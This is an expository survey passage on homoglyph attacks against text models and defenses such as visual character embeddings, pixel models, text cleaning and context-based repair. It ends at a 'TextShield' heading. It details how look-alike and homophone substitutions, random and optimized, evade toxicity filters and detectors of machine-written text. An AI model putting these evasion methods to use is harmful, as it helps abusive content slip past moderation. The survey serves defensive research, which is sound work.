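# Visual character embeddings and pixel-based text models as defenses against homoglyph attacks

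## How look-alike characters mislead text models

A homoglyph attack replaces characters in a text with others that look the same or nearly so. A person reads the text as before, but a program that processes the stored characters receives a different input. In July 2000, scammers used the address paypaI.com, with a capital I in place of the l, to collect PayPal passwords. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) give this as the earliest example they found.

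Look-alike characters also mislead programs that translate text, filter abusive comments or detect machine-written essays. One family of defenses gives these programs information about how the text looks. Some systems use visual character embeddings, which are vectors computed from a picture of each character. Others, called pixel-based models, take an image of the whole text as input. Researchers have tested both ideas as defenses since 2019. How well either can work depends on where the stored text differs from the visible text.

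### From code point to glyph, and from code point to token

Unicode, the standard for computer text, assigns each character a number called a code point. The Latin letter a is U+0061, while the Cyrillic letter а is U+0430. Software usually stores each code point as one to four bytes, using the UTF-8 encoding.

A human reader sees text as an image. A font holds a glyph, or drawn shape, for each code point it covers. Rendering software looks up the glyphs, lays them out in a line and produces the image. Most font designers draw Latin a and Cyrillic а alike, though they don't have to, and the two images can then match pixel for pixel. A table of domain-name characters from IANA, the body that keeps the internet's central registries, marks Latin a (U+0061) as identical to Cyrillic а (U+0430).

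A text model's tokenizer cuts a string into subword tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has a number, which the model uses to look up a row in a table. That row is the token's embedding, a vector of values learned during training. None of these steps uses the glyphs, the visible shapes of the characters.

The tokenizer of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models uses byte-level byte-pair encoding (BPE). It starts from single bytes and joins neighbouring pieces in an order learned from a large body of text, with frequent pairs first. The word "pay" is common in English text, so its three Latin bytes should end up as one token. If a Cyrillic а replaces the Latin a, the two bytes of the Cyrillic letter join, since that letter is common in Russian text. The joining should stop there, because hardly any text has a Latin p next to a Cyrillic а.

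| | Latin a | Cyrillic а |
|---|---|---|
| Code points | U+0070 U+0061 U+0079 | U+0070 U+0430 U+0079 |
| Bytes (UTF-8) | 70 61 79 | 70 D0 B0 79 |
| Expected tokens | pay | p, а, y |
| Rendered text | pay | pаy |

These token boundaries don't depend on where the visible letters begin and end. *Writing-System-Level Tokenizer Adaptation for Byte-Level BPE* (2026) shows that the same tokenizer splits even a single letter, the ґ in the Ukrainian word обґрунтування, into two one-byte tokens. Small changes can also break up a familiar word. In *Robust Open-Vocabulary Translation from Visual Text Representations*, Salesky, Etter and Post (2021) used a BPE vocabulary of about 5,000 entries and got one token for "really" but five for "rea11y", where digit ones replace the two l's.

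Tokenizers that do not fall back on bytes can lose a look-alike character entirely. BPE replaces a character missing from its vocabulary with an unknown-token marker. WordPiece, which the BERT models use, replaces the whole word with the marker, as the Hugging Face course page *WordPiece tokenization* explains. Boucher and colleagues point out that even when the vocabulary includes the unusual character, the model has learned its vector from few examples.

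In one test, Google Translate rendered "paypal" from English to Russian as "PayPal", but when the input contained Cyrillic а, it returned "папа", the Russian for "father". The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) uses the same pair of spellings as its example of confusable strings from mixed scripts.

*SilverSpeak* (Creo and Pudasaini, 2024) examines how homoglyphs mislead seven detectors of machine-written text. Several rely on how predictable the text is to a language model. Replacing characters raises the number of tokens and makes each one less likely, so machine-written prose looks more human by that measure. In a sample text, replacing 10% of the characters changed the tokenization 70% of the time. The detectors' average Matthews correlation coefficient (1 is perfect classification, 0 is no better than chance) fell from 0.64 on clean text to 0.17 with 5% of characters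 replaced, and to −0.01 with every replaceable character replaced.

Large models have learned some homoglyphs from their training data. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that most popular chat models recognize certain look-alikes and restore the original character. Its search also found some look-alikes that people read easily but the models did not recognize.

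### One image, many encodings

Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023), in *When Vision Fails*, call this mismatch the visualization gap and state it formally. Let t be a text, v(t) its rendered image, and U(t) the set of all Unicode strings that encode it. For every t,

U(t) ⇔ {v(t)}

with many strings on the left and one image on the right. All three letters of "pay" have a Cyrillic double (р, а and у), so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 strings already give the same picture, or very nearly. Thirty such letters give over a billion. Invisible characters, such as the zero-width space, enlarge the set without limit.

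Now let E be the step that turns a string into embeddings. A visual defense aims at

E(U(t)) = {t′} ⇔ {v(t)}

which means that every string in U(t) should produce one and the same representation, t′. An ordinary tokenizer fails the condition, since "pay" and "pаy" get different embeddings. A model whose only input is the image v(t) meets it by design.

However, the condition covers only strings that render identically. Adding an accent to the a in "pay" changes the image, so the equation does not limit how far the representation of "pây" can be from that of "pay". To handle "pây", a defense needs similar images to produce similar vectors. No design guarantees this, so researchers have to test for it experimentally.

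### Three kinds of substitution

Results for one kind of substitution therefore do not apply to another, and published studies do not always distinguish between the kinds.

Some substitutions use identical glyphs, such as Latin a and Cyrillic а. The Unicode Consortium publishes one list of characters that fonts should draw with the same glyph and a separate list of characters that people often confuse. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), which tests GPT models on source code, calls only the first group "true" homoglyphs. ICANN (2025), which sets the rules for top-level domain names, likewise separates a "cross-script homoglyph" from a "near homoglyph". If the font draws both characters alike, a pixel-based model receives the same image before and after the attack, so a perfect score on these substitutions is due to the font and is weak evidence about the model.

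Accented and similar-looking characters differ visibly from the letters they replace. An attacker can write â as one code point, U+00E2, or as a plain a followed by a combining mark, U+0302, which the rendering software draws onto the preceding letter. Readers notice the mark but still recognize the letter. In *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019) introduced VIPER, an attack that randomly replaces characters with visually similar ones. They relied largely on changes like these, and remarked that identical-looking Cyrillic letters would have been an even simpler choice. Accents change both the bytes and the pixels, so they also challenge visual defenses. In *When Vision Fails*, Boucher and colleagues search for the combining marks that do the most harm to visual models.

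L33tspeak also replaces letters by convention, as in "h4nche" for the French "hanche" (hip). A 4 looks slightly like a capital A but almost nothing like a small a, so readers understand it mostly because they know the convention. A visual model has to learn the convention from examples or guess from the surrounding letters. Salesky and colleagues group l33tspeak with Unicode look-alikes as visually similar characters, so their scores should be interpreted separately for each test. Some l33tspeak substitutions are also look-alikes. In many fonts the 1 in "rea11y" looks much like an l, and the Unicode Consortium's data list the two as confusable.

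### Defenses

Text cleaning converts suspicious characters to ordinary ones before the tokenizer runs. Adversarial training adds altered examples to the training data so the model learns to withstand them. Visual character embeddings give look-alike characters similar vectors and leave the rest of the model mostly unchanged. Pixel-based models drop the input vocabulary and work on small pieces of an image of the text. A hybrid approach renders the text as an image, reads it back with optical character recognition (OCR), and passes the recovered text to an unmodified model.

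Cleaning takes the least computation of these defenses, so a visual defense that does not beat it is hard to justify. The Unicode Consortium's procedure splits accented letters into letter and mark, deletes invisible characters, and replaces each remaining character with a listed prototype, such as Latin c for Cyrillic с. Two strings are confusable if this produces the same result for both. The procedure is in effect an E that satisfies the equation above for every pair on the list, without using images. It misses pairs that are not on the list, and the Consortium warns that a check for mixed-script look-alikes is likely to flag many legitimate strings. Applying the replacements to ordinary Russian would also corrupt the text.

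In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) tested how well cleaning English text protects a detector of machine-written text built on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model. With 20% substitution, 41% of the machine-written samples escaped detection. NFKC, a standard Unicode normalization that many text systems apply, did not change this rate because it does not convert letters of one script into another. A lookup table of common confusables reduced the rate to 2%.

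That is a strong result for a few lines of code, but the detector makes it look somewhat better than it is. At the same threshold, the detector labelled 76.3% of human-written scientific abstracts as machine-written, and a detector that flags so much text is hard to evade. The table also contained the kind of character that the attack used, and an attacker who knows the table can look for characters outside it.

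### Random and optimized attacks

A random attack alters characters by chance, at a perturbation rate p that the experimenter sets, without using the model. Eger and colleagues apply p to each character separately, whereas Salesky and colleagues apply it to each token of the source text. At p = 0.2, a five-letter word has a 67% chance of at least one change (1 − 0.8⁵) if the rate applies per character, but only a 20% chance if it applies per word. Two robustness curves plotted against p can therefore describe very different texts at the same value of p.

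An optimized attack searches for the alterations that harm a particular model most. *Bad Characters*, by Boucher and colleagues, uses differential evolution for this search. Each candidate is a list of changes and their positions. The search starts with 32 random candidates and runs for at most ten rounds. It combines existing candidates into new ones, submits the altered texts to the model, and keeps a new candidate if it moves the output at least as far from the original output as the one it replaces. The attacker must query the model many times but doesn't need access to its weights. For English–French translation, the search took an average of 432 seconds per sentence.

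Searching for the most damaging changes lets an attacker make fewer of them. The searches allowed no more than five changes per text, and the study found that one can seriously degrade a vulnerable model and three can break most of them. This finding covers invisible characters, reordering and deletion as well as homoglyphs. A model that holds up when a tenth of the characters in a text change at random may still fail after three well-chosen changes, so robustness to random noise is weak evidence of security. Despite its name, the "greedy" attack in *SilverSpeak* replaces every character it can, without searching.

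### Scores, and how they mislead

Four measures recur in this literature besides plain accuracy:

- BLEU scores a translation by the words and short word sequences it shares with a reference translation; higher is better.
- chrF does the same with short sequences of characters, so a nearly correct word earns partial credit.
- Perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(tᵢ)), where N is the number of tokens and p(tᵢ) the probability that a language model gives to each token after the ones before it; lower means more predictable text.
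- Word error rate counts the wrong, missing and extra words in a transcript and divides by the number of words in the reference; lower is better.

To compare tasks with different measures, Eger and colleagues divide each model's score under attack by its score on clean text, s*(p) = s(p)/s(0). When the score is accuracy, this ratio is retained accuracy. The ratio is meaningful only alongside the clean score. Suppose that model A falls from 95% to 76% under attack, and model B from 60% to 57%. A retains 0.80 and B retains 0.95, so B looks much more robust, but A is still more accurate on the attacked text by 19 percentage points. Even a program that ignores its input and always gives the same answer retains 1.00.

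The underlying performance score can also stay well above zero when a model can no longer distinguish between classes. Eger and colleagues note that a classifier which always picks the majority class gets 0.5 on the area under the ROC curve, a common score for toxicity filters. A filter that starts at 0.95 and falls to that level would still retain 0.53 of its original score. Creo and Pudasaini ran into a similar problem with F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of targets found. One detector under attack scored 0.67 while labelling almost every text as machine-written. Labelling every text that way also scores 0.67 on a test set that is half human and half machine.

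## The VIPER attack and character embeddings made from images

In 2019, Eger and colleagues tested how well language models handle look-alike characters, and whether giving the models a small image of each character would help. They attacked models for four tasks with VIPER, asked people to read text altered in the same way, and compared four defenses. Most language models no longer build words from characters as theirs did, but several later studies reuse VIPER.

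### How VIPER alters text

VIPER, short for "visual perturber", has two settings. One is the probability p. The other is a character embedding space (CES), which determines the substitutes for each character. VIPER(p, CES) goes through a text as follows:

1. At each character, decide at random, with probability p, whether to replace it.
2. If so, draw a substitute from the character's nearest neighbours in the chosen space, of which there are at most 20.
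3. Move on to the next character, and decide again without regard to earlier choices.

Even at a low replacement probability of p = 0.1 per character, VIPER alters about 41% of five-letter words (1 − 0.9⁵), or about eight in a comment of twenty such words.

Eger and colleagues built three character spaces, including an image-based one called ICES. A Python library draws each character on a grid of 24 × 24 pixels, each with a grey value from 0 to 255. Joining the rows end to end gives a vector of 576 numbers. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how alike the characters look. The neighbours of A in this space include the similarly shaped letter Λ.

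The description-based space, DCES, uses the official Unicode names, such as LATIN SMALL LETTER A for a and LATIN SMALL LETTER A WITH GRAVE for à. Characters whose names mention the same letter in the same case count as neighbours, all equally close. Some neighbours look quite different, such as i and the Cyrillic и, which is named CYRILLIC SMALL LETTER I but looks like a reversed n. On average, the image-based and description-based spaces share only four or five of a character's 20 neighbours.

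The "easy" space, ECES, gives each of the 52 upper- and lower-case English letters a single substitute. Eger and colleagues picked these by hand, adding a mark above or below the letter, such as ĉ for c.

The VIPER experiments used the description-based and easy spaces to attack the models and kept the image-based space for the defenses, because a defense that measures similarity exactly as the attacker does would have an unrealistic advantage.

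### What human readers recovered

Eger and colleagues asked six university employees and students, all native or near-native English speakers, to type the original versions of altered sentences. The participants saw unaltered text, text with easy substitutions, and text with image-based or description-based substitutions at rates from 0.2 to 0.8. The researchers scored each answer by counting the character edits needed to turn it into the original and dividing by the length of the longer of the two.

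Even at p = 0.8, readers recovered at least 93% of characters on average. They restored 75% of sentences with the easy substitutions exactly, about the same as the 72.5% of unaltered sentences they copied without error. Image-based substitutions were harder to read than description-based ones, probably because they can turn one letter into another, such as h into b. They also change digits, which readers can seldom guess from context.

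If errors fell independently, a reader who got 93% of characters right would get only about 70% (0.93⁵) of five-letter words right. Errors probably cluster in a few hard words, so the true share should be higher, but heavily altered text still took some effort to read.

### Damage on four tasks

The four tasks differ in how much text each decision covers. The pronunciation model converts a word's letters into phonetic symbols. Part-of-speech tagging labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, and chunking groups words into phrases. The toxicity classifier gives a whole comment up to six labels, such as "insult" or "threat".

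With description-based substitutes, the pronunciation score fell by 40% from its clean level at p = 0.1. At p = 0.4, three taggers all scored below 60% of their clean levels. Chunking scores fell more than tagging scores, and the largest drop Eger and colleagues report is 82%. The toxicity classifier's score fell by 30% only at p = 0.9.

These percentages are hard to compare. The pronunciation score is the inverse of the number of errors, so a 40% loss means errors rose by a factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The toxicity score is the area under the ROC curve, which has a practical minimum near 0.5, so a 30% loss takes a filter that starts at 0.95 almost two thirds of the way to that minimum. The toxicity classifier may therefore be less robust than its curve suggests.

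The easy and description-based attacks did almost the same damage, although people found text altered by the easy attack much easier to read. A model that looks up characters by code point can handle ĉ as poorly as a badly distorted c.

Toxicity filters are also the most likely real target, so Eger and colleagues looked at individual comments. They defined a comment's "toxicity level" as the sum of its six label probabilities. At p = 0.1, description-based substitution lowered this level for 24.1% of toxic comments and raised it for 3.2% of harmless ones. The 24.1% counts every decrease, however small, so it doesn't measure how many comments would get past a filter.

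Some decreases were large. One comment's level fell from 3.29 to 0.11 after the attack altered a telling word, while altering "he" in another comment barely changed its level. In 55% of the successful attacks, VIPER happened to alter a word from a hand-made list of 20 offensive words. An optimized attack could target such words on purpose.

### Putting pictures into ELMo

For all tasks except pronunciation, the models took their word vectors from ELMo, a 2018 language model. ELMo suited the experiment because it builds each word's vector from the word's characters and has no fixed list of words. It looks up a vector for each character, and a convolutional network combines these into one word vector by sliding small filters along the word. Two recurrent layers then process the sentence in both directions and adjust each word's vector to its context.

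Eger and colleagues trained two versions of ELMo. One, SELMo ("standard ELMo"), learns its character vectors from text as usual, but for 30,000 characters instead of the original's 256. These vectors carry almost no visual information. The nearest neighbours of "e" are mostly unrelated Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters, probably because rare characters appear too seldom in training for their vectors to move far from their random starting values.

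VELMo, for "visually-informed ELMo", uses the 576 pixel values as the character's vector and keeps them fixed during training. The vector for ê starts out close to the vector for e, even if ê never occurs in the training text. Each character's picture is drawn only once, which adds little computation. Training ELMo itself took a lot of computation, so Eger and colleagues halved the size of its output vectors and ran five passes over the training data instead of ten, for both versions.

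### Four defenses compared

Adversarial training replaced characters in the task's training data with image-based neighbours at a rate of 0.2. Higher rates did not seem to help. The image-embedding defense used VELMo in place of SELMo, or fed the pixel vectors directly to the pronunciation model. A third defense combined adversarial training with image embeddings. Rule-based recovery cleaned the input without changing the model, replacing every non-standard character with the English letter or punctuation mark nearest to it in the image-based space.

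To compare them, Eger and colleagues computed the gain

Δ(p) = σ(p)/s(0) − s(p)/s(0)

where σ(p) is the score of the defended model at rate p and s(p) that of the undefended one. Both terms are divided by the undefended model's clean score. A defense that harms clean text therefore shows a negative gain at p = 0, which retained accuracy would hide.

Against description-based substitutes, adversarial training raised chunking scores by 17 percentage points and tagging scores by 12 at p = 0.5, but did not improve pronunciation. Image embeddings greatly improved pronunciation but made tagging and chunking slightly worse. Together, the two defenses raised tagging scores by about 20 points, more than the sum of their separate effects.

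The easy attack has one substitute per letter, which shares most of its pixels with the original. Rule-based recovery almost completely undid this attack at every rate. Against description-based substitutes, the combined defense did better than recovery on every task except toxicity. Recovery maps each substitute to a single letter, and for a character like и the closest English letter by shape may well be the wrong one.

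None of the defenses restored full performance. At p = 0.9, the chunker with both adversarial training and image embeddings still reached less than 60% of its score on clean text.

### Why pictures alone did not help tagging

Eger and colleagues suggest that ELMo's later layers dampen the effect of the character images. As evidence, they compared the vector of each clean sentence with that of its altered version. VELMo usually gave the pair a higher cosine similarity than SELMo, but the difference was small on average.

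A second check in the same study, however, counted how often a clean sentence is closer to its own altered version than to an unrelated sentence. With description-based substitutes at p = 0.4, this held in 81% of cases for VELMo and 38% for SELMo. With every character altered, the figures were 34% and 1%. So a good deal of visual information gets through the later layers, at least enough to identify a sentence.

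A mismatch between training and test data explains the tagging results better. VELMo gives an altered word a vector similar to the clean word's but not identical. The tagger had trained only on the vectors of clean words, so it had not learned which differences to ignore. With adversarial training it can learn this, which would explain why the image embeddings helped only in combination with that training. Eger and colleagues similarly explain that recovery beat image embeddings alone because recovery turns the input back into the kind of text the model trained on.

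They also suspected that adversarial training simply makes a model more tolerant of damaged input, much as dropout does by setting random values to zero during training. To test this, they trained with random substitutes that did not resemble the original characters. This also improved robustness, but less than training with look-alikes did, so part of the benefit comes from exposure to damage of any kind.

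Recovery slightly reduced performance on clean text because the rule also rewrites foreign characters that belong in English sentences. The combined defense may also reduce accuracy on clean text. For two unaltered sample comments with a true toxicity level of 4, it lowered the predicted levels from 3.29 to 3.11 and from 3.26 to 2.14.

### Learning the shape of a character

Comparing pixels one by one is a crude measure of visual similarity. If ink counts as 1 and background as 0, a vertical stroke one pixel wide and the same stroke moved one pixel to the right share no ink pixels. Their cosine similarity is therefore 0, although a reader sees the same shape. Eger and colleagues noticed this problem with small raised letters, whose vectors were unlike those of the full-size versions.

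Liu, Jiang and Wu (2020), in *Visual Attack and Defense on Text*, tried to fix this with a convolutional network that learned to recognize 4,378 characters. They drew each character 320 times on a larger grid of 100 × 100 pixels, varying the font, size and angle and adding specks of noise. After training, they used the output of the last convolutional layer, 1,152 numbers, as the character's vector. The final layer gave much worse neighbours, because it picks the single right character and so tends to discard what similar characters have in common.

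Three volunteers then judged which neighbours looked like the original. For the 52 English letters, the learned vectors yielded 697 usable substitutes and the raw pixels yielded 572, so the learned vectors were modestly more useful to an attacker.

Liu and colleagues defended a classifier that reads text character by character by putting a small image network in front of it and training the two together on news topics, encyclopedia entries and Yelp reviews. They also corrected a flaw in the 2019 test. The image-based and description-based spaces overlap, so adversarial training with one included some of the characters later used in attacks from the other. Liu and colleagues split the shared characters evenly between training and testing.

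The image network alone made the classifier more robust, and adversarial training improved robustness further, most of all on the encyclopedia entries. Accuracy on clean text was as good as the ordinary classifier's. On Yelp reviews, the combined defense still lost up to 15% of its accuracy under attack, partly because some description-based substitutes look nothing like the letters they replace.

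Here pictures helped a text classifier without any adversarial training, as they had helped the pronunciation model in 2019. In both cases the task model read the pictures directly, without a separately trained language model in between, which fits the mismatch explanation. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of pictures, because the ordinary classifier gave every unknown character the same vector of zeros. When Liu and colleagues replaced the learned features with raw pixels, the classifier did about as well. The extra training needed to learn those features produced better attacks but no clear gain in defense.

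### After ELMo

BERT and RoBERTa, which soon replaced ELMo, take subword tokens as input, so they have no character vectors that image-based embeddings could replace. Glyph features remained in use mainly in Chinese models, where a single character is often a token. Other researchers dropped the tokenizer and rendered whole sentences as images.

The newer models were no less fragile. In *From Hero to Zéroe*, Eger and Benz (2020) attacked RoBERTa with ten alterations, including typos, shuffled letters and visual substitutes. To find look-alikes, they trained a network to compress and redraw pictures of about 65,000 characters, and used the 256 numbers in each compressed picture as that character's vector. They did not use these vectors as a defense.

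The attack in their study selects a share p of the words and then replaces each letter of those words with probability p, so at p = 0.2 it changes only about 4% of letters. The table gives RoBERTa's scores under the visual attack for tagging, toxicity and inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither). The columns marked "trained" give its scores after adversarial training on visual substitutes.

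| p | Tagging, % | Tagging, trained, % | Inference, % | Toxicity, ROC area | Toxicity, trained, ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.7 | 95.7 | 90.4 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 80.5 | 88.0 | 53.1 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 48.1 | 66.6 | 35.3 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 22.4 | 31.4 | 34.4 | 0.48 | 0.85 |

Guessing gets about 33% on the inference task, so at p = 0.5 the model did little better than chance. Eger and Benz attribute the damage partly to the tokenizer, which splits words at unknown characters. The extra tokens can also push the end of a text past the model's length limit.

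Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on tagging by about one point and improved the clean toxicity score. The "trained" columns overstate the benefit, because a real defender would not know which attack was coming. When Eger and Benz trained on every alteration except the visual one, the inference score at p = 0.2 still rose from 53.1% to 70.8%, while the score on clean text fell by 1.4 points. Training on alterations such as typos and shuffled letters evidently also helps against visual substitutions.

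### Repairing the text first

Rule-based recovery suits subword models well, since it works before the tokenizer. The 2019 version looks at one character at a time. Keller, Mackensen and Eger (2021), in *BERT-Defense*, added context. Their system first compares an altered word with every entry in BERT's vocabulary and counts the edits needed to get from one to the other. Fewer edits mean a higher probability. It then hides the word, asks BERT which words would fit the gap, and multiplies the two probabilities:

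P(w | spelling, context) ∝ P(w | spelling) × P(w | context)

The system goes through the sentence in this way, using its improved guesses for some words as context for the others. It makes about two BERT calls per token for each way of dividing the text into words. One version uses picture-based vectors outside the language model to give a smaller penalty for swapping characters that look alike.

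Keller and colleagues tested it on 400 sentences altered in various ways, including with description-based look-alikes. The version given knowledge of the attacks matched crowd-workers overall, and the general version did slightly worse. Both restored the meaning better than an ordinary spellchecker.

Using context brings a new risk, because a wrong repair can still read well. When an attack cut off word endings, the system changed "Two larg dog runnin in some grass" to "a large dog running in some grass", reducing two dogs to one. It also introduced some errors into unaltered sentences, more than the spellchecker but slightly fewer than the crowd-workers, who made copying mistakes.

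Much simpler cleaning can undo much of VIPER's effect. Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2022), in *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers*, attacked five systems: two built on BERT, an ensemble of older neural networks, a word list and Google's Perspective API. The systems caught between 54% and 69% of offensive tweets when the text was unaltered. Description-based substitution at p = 0.4 lowered that rate by an average of 54 percentage points, to about 9%.

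Rusert and colleagues then replaced each non-standard character with the letter given in its Unicode name. The average loss fell from 54 points to 13, and the average across all four VIPER settings fell from 37 to 7. This is close to a best case for the defender because the attack picks its characters from the same list of names.

The cleaning itself seems to cause part of the remaining loss. After cleaning, each system had the same loss from the easy attack at p = 0.1 as at p = 0.4, and the word list lost nothing at either rate, so the cleaning must have restored the letters completely. Yet the ensemble caught 18 points fewer offensive tweets than before, and one of the BERT systems caught 8 fewer. The handling of emoji and other symbols may be responsible, though Rusert and colleagues do not examine this.

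Their own attack replaced whole words with evasive alternatives learned from millions of deleted tweets, for example "phising" for "fake". Depending on the setup, it lowered the catch rate by 11 to 46 points on the three neural systems and Perspective. This drop is smaller than VIPER's at p = 0.4 without cleaning, but a character table cannot reverse the word substitutions. Human judges found that only 62% of 50 altered tweets kept their meaning. An older attack that deletes all spaces and adds the word "love" lowered the ensemble's catch rate by 64 points, but lowered those of the BERT systems, which split run-together words before classifying, by 0 and 14 points.

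### Predicting whether altered text stays legible

Most of these studies assume that people can read the altered text. Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) measured this legibility in *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*. They replaced some of the letters in 7,600 common English words with look-alikes from a pool of about 12,000 Unicode characters, then showed crowd-workers two altered versions of the same word. The workers chose the more legible one or answered that both or neither were legible. For 92.7% of the test pairs, at least two of three workers gave the same answer.

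Seth and colleagues then trained models to give each altered word a legibility score s. A score above 0 means the word is legible. The probability that version 1 is easier to read than version 2 is σ(s₁ − s₂), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Their best model, which started from the OCR system TrOCR, reached an F1 of 0.91 when classifying words as legible or illegible and picked the more legible of two versions 86% of the time.

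The share of letters replaced and the closeness of the substitutes predicted legibility poorly. A model given only those two numbers scored 0.67, slightly below the 0.68 from calling every word legible. Plain pixel similarity scored 0.85. Two attacks with the same perturbation rate, such as VIPER's p, can therefore differ greatly in how legible they leave the text.

ByT5, a language model that reads bytes and receives no images, scored 0.89 on legibility but only 77% on choosing the better version. Seth and colleagues infer that it had learned some visual similarity from its original training text. The evidence for this is weak because they divided the data by word, not by character, so ByT5 could have learned during fine-tuning which substitutes tend to be legible and then been tested on the same ones.

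They used the legibility model to filter attacks on Detoxify, a toxicity classifier built on BERT. Their substitutes did more damage than VIPER's description-based ones when few letters were changed, and were also easier to read when many were changed. GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, restored fewer of their words than of VIPER's, even though people had judged their words legible.

VIPER's easy attack barely affected Detoxify, because Detoxify's tokenizer strips most accents and turns "Ťĥâňk ýôŭ" back into "Thank you". This conflicts with the results of Rusert and colleagues, whose two BERT systems lost 54 and 63 points to the easy attack at p = 0.4. The difference might be because some BERT tokenizers remove accents and others keep them, but neither study includes a test of this.

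The legibility data also have limits. Workers judged single words in one font, and readers can often work out a word from its sentence, so Seth and colleagues regard their estimates as a lower bound. But unlike the annotators in 2019, the workers did not type what they read, so they could rate a word as perfectly legible even if they misread it, for example by reading "man" as "ban". Seth and colleagues left out words of fewer than four letters to make this less likely.

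They also point out that defenses that read text back with OCR can miss the intended word. Given a picture of "Mex!(0", the standard TrOCR model returned the same characters, where a person would read "Mexico".

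## Glyph encoders in Chinese text classifiers

Researchers gave language models pictures of Chinese characters before anyone used such pictures as a defense. Many Chinese characters consist of smaller components, some of which carry meaning while others hint at the pronunciation. For example, 液 (liquid), 河 (river) and 湖 (lake) all have the water component 氵 on the left. An ordinary embedding table has a separate row for each character, so nothing a model learns about 河 carries over to 湖. Common characters appear often enough for the model to learn them separately, but a rare one may appear only a few times in the training data.

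### Pictures for rare characters

In *Learning Character-level Compositionality with Visual Features*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2017) tested whether images of characters would help with rare ones. The task was to sort Chinese, Japanese and Korean Wikipedia article titles into 12 subjects, such as sports or religion. The titles average only six to nine characters, so each character matters.

A small convolutional network converted a 36 × 36 image of each character into a vector of 128 numbers. A recurrent network then processed these vectors in order and predicted the title's subject. The two networks were trained together on the titles. The baseline was the same classifier with an ordinary embedding table in place of the convolutional network. The table below gives both classifiers' accuracy on all test titles and on the 100 titles with the rarest characters.

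| | All titles, lookup, % | All titles, pictures, % | Rarest 100, lookup, % | Rarest 100, pictures, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese | 55.0 | 54.3 | 22 | 49 |
| Simplified Chinese | 55.4 | 54.0 | 25 | 53 |
| Japanese | 49.1 | 47.8 | 30 | 35 |
| Korean | 47.7 | 42.1 | 44 | 33 |

Character images more than doubled accuracy on the rarest Chinese titles, but only a very small group of titles benefited. On the 1,000 rarest traditional titles, the two models tied at 35%. The Japanese gain was not statistically significant, and the images lowered accuracy in Korean. The Korean dataset was by far the smallest and may have been too small to train the image network.

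The picture-based model did slightly worse overall because similar pictures push characters towards similar vectors even when their meanings differ, a constraint that a lookup table does not have. Averaging the two models' predictions gave better results than either model alone on all four datasets, so each had learned something the other had not. Training with pictures took 30 times as long, though the finished model ran at the same speed.

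One experiment by Liu and colleagues resembles an attack, although they did not test any actual attacks. They trained the picture model on traditional characters and tested it on simplified ones, which have fewer strokes. Its accuracy was about 40%, compared with 55% for a model trained on simplified text. However, many characters are the same in both scripts, and the test did not include a lookup model, so it is hard to tell how much of the 40% came from the pictures.

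### ChineseBERT

Later systems added pronunciation. An early example, *Phonetic-enriched Text Representation for Chinese Sentiment Analysis with Reinforcement Learning* (2019), used sound features along with visual features from a network that compresses each character's image into 512 numbers.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *ChineseBERT*, built both kinds of information into a large pretrained model. ChineseBERT computes three vectors for every character:

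- The character vector comes from an ordinary embedding table.
- The glyph vector comes from three 24 × 24 images of the character in different fonts. The model flattens the pixels into one list and multiplies them by a learned matrix.
- The pinyin vector comes from the character's pronunciation in pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters, with a mark for the tone. A small convolutional network reads the letters.

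The model joins the three vectors end to end, and a learned layer reduces the result to the usual size. The rest of the model is an ordinary BERT. The model includes pinyin mainly to distinguish between a character's meanings. For example, 乐 means "music" when pronounced yuè and "happy" when pronounced lè.

On clean text, the base-sized model from Sun and colleagues scored only slightly higher than a Chinese RoBERTa of the same size, with 79.6% against 78.8% on an inference task and 59.0% against 56.9% on short news items. They also pretrained versions without glyphs, pinyin or both, and compared them on finding names in text. The F1 score was 79.8 with neither, 80.5 with glyphs alone, 80.1 with pinyin alone and 81.7 with both. This is the cleanest measurement of a glyph channel in this group of models, but it covers one dataset of unaltered text, so it doesn't show whether glyphs help against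 attacks.

There is also reason to doubt that ChineseBERT would resist homoglyph attacks well. If an attacker swaps a character for a look-alike, the glyph vector may change little, but the character vector changes completely, and the model has never learned to give it less weight.

### What glyphs can and cannot catch

*Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) illustrates visual substitution with the sentence 池塘里的水很清, "the water in the pond is clear". Deleting the water component from 池 (pond) leaves 也, a common character that means "also". Chinese readers still understand 也塘里的水很清, but a model that looks up each character's vector in a table gets the vector for "also".

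A glyph encoder can use the visual similarity between 池 and 也, because 池 contains 也. The component is squeezed into the right-hand side of 池 but fills the square on its own, so a pixel-by-pixel comparison would miss much of the resemblance. A convolutional network is more likely to detect it. The pronunciation channel doesn't help, since 池 is pronounced chí and 也 is pronounced yě.

Homophone substitution can replace a character with one that looks different. To get 色情 (porn) past a filter, for example, Chinese users may write 涩情, which is also pronounced sè qíng. The characters 色 and 涩 share no component, so training a glyph encoder on shapes would not give them similar embeddings.

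| Replacement | Shape | Sound | Channel that can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 池 → 也 | shared component | chí → yě | glyph |
| 色 → 涩 | unrelated | sè → sè | pronunciation |
| 赌 → 堵 | shared component | dǔ → dǔ | both |

Cases like 赌 → 堵, where the characters both look and sound alike, are common because the shared component is often the one that indicates the sound. The standard example of a glyph attack in the TextShield study below is 赌博 (gambling) written as 堵搏, where both replacement characters are also homophones of the originals. A model that classifies such text correctly may have used either the shape or the sound of the characters, which makes experiments hard to interpret.

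Splitting a character into its components causes a different problem for encoders that render one character at a time. An attacker can replace 加 (add) with 力口, two characters that together look much like the original. The encoder then produces two images, neither of which is close to 加.

### TextShield

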